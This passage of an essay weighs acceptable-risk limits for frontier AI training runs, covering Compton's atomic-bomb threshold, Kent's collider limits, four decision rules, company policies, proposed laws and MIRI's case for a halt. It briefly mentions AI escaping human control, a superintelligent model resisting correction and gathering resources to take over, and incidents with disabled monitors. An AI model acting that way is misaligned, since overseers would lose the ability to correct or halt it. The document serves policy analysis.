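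Buck's article may not be reliable either. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* notes that many of the article's quotes from Compton repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, since Compton never corrected a story that made him look as if he had gambled with humanity's future.

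Later writers disagree even about the number. Horgan (2023), in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*, gives one in three million. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) gives three in 100,000, which is 90 times as high. That paper calls the story apocryphal but uses the name "Compton constant" for the probability that powerful AI escapes human control.

The threshold therefore shows little about what the physicists calculated. At most, it shows the risk one senior scientist would accept to build the bomb during a war with Nazi Germany.

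### From a probability to expected deaths

A one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, and Compton's threshold amounts to 24,000. The actual outcome would be either no deaths or 8 billion. An expected death toll is an average over many such gambles, so using it to measure a single one needs some justification.

Kent assumes that people are normally averse to risk, so a gamble is at least as bad as getting its average outcome for certain. Kent also assumes that N deaths are at least N times as bad as one. On these premises, a 2 in 100 million chance of killing 6 billion people is at least as bad as certainly killing 120. Kent thought no government would have authorised the RHIC collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. Alvaro de Rujula, who led a CERN panel on collider risks, called it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the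 world's population, but Kent's conclusion follows if one accepts the premises.

Kent then compared the collider with nuclear waste. Britain's radiological protection board required the risk of serious harm from a waste site to stay below 1 in 100,000 per year, and wanted operators to keep reducing it until it was below 1 in a million. The accidents in question would typically kill about five people. The same number of expected deaths, spread over a population of 6 billion, gives a limit for extinction of about

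10⁻⁶ × 5 / (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ per year

This counts only people now alive. If 10 billion people, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years, extinction would also prevent about 10¹⁷ future lives. Kent's limit then falls to 10⁻²² per year. He admits that counting future lives is controversial, and suggests testing one's view of it by asking whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone.

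An AI safety argument cannot meet even the weaker of these limits. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is unsound, the chance of extinction given that it is unsound would have to be below about one in a trillion. A physicist might defend such a figure for a collider, where disaster requires several unlikely facts about nature, but it is hard to imagine anyone defending it for a model that can write and run code. Kent's standard would therefore forbid every training run in which extinction is a serious possibility.

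Kent considered the complaint that such strict limits would halt progress. He replied that people should change the policy if it proved impossible to apply consistently, but should not assume beforehand that every interesting experiment must go ahead. He partly accepted the objection that his calculation ignores benefits. Research might one day save many lives, and that could justify some risk. But a developer who argues this way is claiming that the risk is worth taking, and can no longer call it negligible.

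The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. Buhl, Sett and colleagues gave an example of an objective in which the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people or more is below one in ten million per year. That limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths a year if the event kills exactly 1,000 people, but 800 if it kills everyone. A developer should therefore set a much lower limit for extinction than for a serious accident.

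### Four rules for deciding

Organisations use several rules to decide whether a risk is acceptable. To compare them, suppose that a catastrophe in the three-month example would kill a million people. If the developer takes its argument at face value, the risk is 0.06%, or 600 expected deaths. If it allows for the chance that the argument is wrong, the risk is 0.55%, or about 5,500 expected deaths. (All the numbers are invented.)

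| Rule | Test in this example | Decision at 0.06% | Decision at 0.55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | The risk must be below 0.1% | Start | Do not start |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Add a $3 billion safeguard that halves the risk, unless it costs more than $5 million per life saved | Start without it, since it costs $10 million per life | Add it first, since it costs about $1.1 million per life |
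| Comparison with others | The risk must be below the 0.2% that a rival's run would create anyway | Start | Do not start |
| Benefits against harm | Expected deaths must be below the 2,000 lives that the model would save | Start | Do not start |

A developer that ignores its own uncertainty gets a more convenient answer under all four rules. The rules differ in what else the argument has to show and in how a developer could exploit them.

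**A fixed limit** requires an upper bound on the total risk. Its advantage is that people with no stake in the project can agree on it beforehand, as Kent recommended. But the decision then depends on one number, so if the limit is 0.1%, a developer who estimates the risk at 0.11% has a strong incentive to find a reason to lower the estimate. The limit must also take repetition into account. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* points out that if each new system carries some risk, the chance of keeping control shrinks exponentially with the number of systems. At 0.1% per run, it falls to one half after about 693 runs.

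It also matters who chooses the limit. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson, 2016) notes that American regulators often act when a private company creates a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person. Yet the Department of Energy judged the risk of its own collider, and started it after one model had put the upper limit on the chance of destroying the Earth at 1 in 10,000. Johnson calculates that a risk of that size is equivalent to more than 700,000 certain deaths.

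According to Feakins and colleagues, British safety regulation is based on the principle of **reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable**. Whoever owns the risk may stop reducing it when the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A developer arguing that a training run is safe therefore has to list the safeguards it hasn't adopted and explain why each isn't worth adding. A lower estimate of the risk makes every safeguard seem to achieve less.

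Feakins and colleagues suggest that this principle helps with a problem in ordinary risk assessment, where even a negligible chance of extinction seems infinitely serious. It helps only partly, because someone still has to value what a safeguard prevents, and no finite cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. The principle alone also cannot rule out a run, because a developer that has done everything practicable could go ahead with a 5% risk. The British rule for nuclear waste avoids this by combining a hard limit with a duty to keep reducing the risk below it.

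**Comparison with others** is the test in some company policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one that considers only "net new" outcomes, which nobody could bring about with existing tools. This is sensible for information that anyone can already find in a library. For a training run, the developer has to show what its rivals would do, and it knows much less about that than about its own plans. It can also pass the test by exaggerating how dangerous its rivals are. If ten developers each accept a 0.2% risk because the others would create it anyway, the total risk is about 2%.

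People at CERN and Brookhaven discussed a similar "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, about one in a billion per year. Kent disagreed, arguing that an industry that killed 10,000 people a year without their consent could not excuse itself by saying that far more people die naturally. An AI developer has a better case if its run would replace a more dangerous one, but then it must show that the more dangerous run would not also happen.

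Weighing benefits against harm requires estimating both, and an optimistic developer can overestimate the benefits and underestimate the harm. The people at risk also may not be the ones who benefit.

Under any of these rules, independent reviewers, rather than the developer, could estimate the chance that the argument is wrong. A regulator could also assume a high chance of failure for any argument that outsiders haven't tested, so that the developer would have to produce evidence to lower that estimate.

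### What companies and laws require

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* explains that, under established risk management standards, an organisation decides during planning how much risk it will accept, before it analyses the risks. AI companies have generally used capability thresholds instead, promising to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a certain dangerous thing. These promises specify when to act, but not how much risk may remain afterwards.

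Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, defends these "if-then commitments" as early versions that companies can try out and improve. He thinks a mature understanding of AI risks could easily take decades, which is too slow to be useful. He would prefer critics to ask how often companies revise their commitments and whether they resolve the open questions, rather than attack the lack of rigour. This is a good reason to accept vague commitments for a while, but a company can also revise a commitment when it becomes burdensome to keep.

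Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026, it adopted version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026). In effect, the commitment to pause now depends on competitors' progress as well as Anthropic's own safeguards. The change makes sense if a pause would only let a less careful company take the lead. But American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, so the condition for pausing may seldom be met. Anthropic can still choose to slow down, as it did when it delayed pretraining in November.

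The law requires little before a training run. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce risks and report incidents, but the lawyer Stijn Huijts argues that internal research models and pre-market testing generally fall outside the Act's scope. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use, which is different from requiring a safety argument before training begins.

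Amodei proposed a law on 30 November that would require companies to assess the risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, Asianet Newsable reports. They would also wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he also wants to block the training of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Zvi Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could make them hard to game. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework written for SB 53 and another that it treats as its real policy.

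Liability alone is not enough because, as Johnson points out, compensation cannot make the responsible party bear the cost of killing millions of people or permanently changing the planet.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would avoid safety arguments altogether. It would ban training with more than 10²⁴ operations, slightly below what the leading models of August 2025 needed, and monitor runs above 10²². Sixteen advanced chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, and 1,600 can perform 10²⁴ in the same time. Its drafters would prefer to limit capabilities, but say that nobody can confidently predict these before training. Inspectors can count chips, but the limit still rests on a judgement that models below it are safe enough. Better training methods would weaken the limit, so the treaty would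 also restrict research on them.

### Can good practice make the risk very small?

Amodei believes developers can never reduce the risk to zero but can make it very small through the right choices. OpenAI's incidents in 2026 partly support his view, because engineers know how to fix problems such as monitors that are switched off and a job that fails to stop. Mowshowitz disagrees with Amodei's conclusion but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's models. Anthropic has moved more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues.

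Amodei also considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that AI has great benefits and that authoritarian states must not build it first. If a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the world might be in more danger. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes safe development is possible, or how he would find out that it isn't. Amodei's "very small" could mean one in a thousand or one in a billion. The 18,000 fixes are real work, but they don't show how many problems remain.

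Outsiders also have to take much of this on trust. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run, and that Anthropic alone decides when it is satisfied. But the piece concedes that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because it had disclosed a delay in its October share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

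### Should training stop?

*The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that nobody should build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people in every field, until there is a scientific consensus that it won't destroy humanity. Rob Bensinger mainly wrote the essay, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who work at MIRI, reviewed it. MIRI's leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

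They argue that training rewards behaviour and cannot put a chosen goal into a model. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but people ended up wanting sweet and fatty food, which was once a sign of good nutrition and now leads them to junk food. A superintelligent model with a slightly wrong goal would have reason to resist correction and gather resources. A theory connecting training to later behaviour might solve the problem, but developers could test it properly only once, when the model has a real chance to take over.

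MIRI's case for stopping does not depend on its 90% figure, because even a 1% risk would mean 80 million expected deaths. A critic therefore has to argue that the risk is far lower than MIRI thinks, or that stopping would not reduce it. MIRI offers no calculation for its figure, and each step of its reasoning is open to dispute. Small training runs pose no such threat, but MIRI answers that nobody can predict which run will be dangerous, so humanity would probably not survive waiting for clear evidence of danger.

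MIRI agrees with Amodei that a careful company can't solve the problem by stopping on its own. It concludes that governments should create an "off switch", the monitoring and legal powers needed to halt advanced AI development worldwide. A halt would allow research on controlling superintelligence to take several generations.

### When is waiting worth it?

A developer could also delay a run for as long as the delay produces useful evidence. Kent thought that further theory and cautious experiments could almost certainly have lowered the limits on RHIC's risk before the full experiment began. Weapons scientists did further theoretical work before the first hydrogen bomb test. Horgan quotes the historian Alex Wellerstein, who says that in 1951 Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to recalculate, from first principles, the risk of igniting the atmosphere. Breit's group improved on the method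 of LA-602 and reached essentially the same conclusion.

In the three-month example, there is a 10% chance that the argument is unsound. If it is unsound, there is a 5% chance that a million people will die, or 50,000 expected deaths. Suppose each six weeks of checks would find 60% of the remaining flaws, and the developer would repair any it found. Waiting six weeks then gives a 6% chance of finding a flaw, so it prevents about 3,000 expected deaths. If the checks keep finding nothing, the next four six-week periods prevent about 1,300, 500, 200 and 80 expected deaths.

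Suppose that each delay also leads to 100 deaths that the finished model would have prevented by speeding up medical research. If the rule is to weigh benefits against harm, the developer should wait 24 weeks and then start, because a fifth round of checks would lead to more deaths than it prevented. A stricter rule could still forbid the run. If a more dangerous rival would use the time to get ahead, the delay does more harm and should be shorter. A delay without any checks has no benefit to offset this harm, unless it prevents harm in some other way.

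### Where the positions differ

Much of the disagreement depends on what share of the important flaws developers can find before a run. Amodei's position requires that share to be high. MIRI would say that it is close to zero for superintelligence, because finding the flaws requires a theory that nobody has. If so, six weeks of checks would achieve almost nothing, and the choice would be between a very long halt and a very large risk. A good way to estimate the share for today's models is to plant known flaws in a safety case and see how many the reviewers catch, though this can't measure how many flaws are beyond anyone's understanding.

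The positions also differ on how much time there is. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, but Mowshowitz thinks the lead is larger. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If rivals have sped up as much, they now make as much progress during a six-week delay as they did during a three-month delay then.

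The last factual question is whether governments could enforce a worldwide halt. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If Amodei would, his main disagreement with MIRI is about whether such an agreement is possible, and work on how to verify compliance could help settle it. If he would not, he and MIRI disagree about how dangerous the technology is or how much its benefits are worth.
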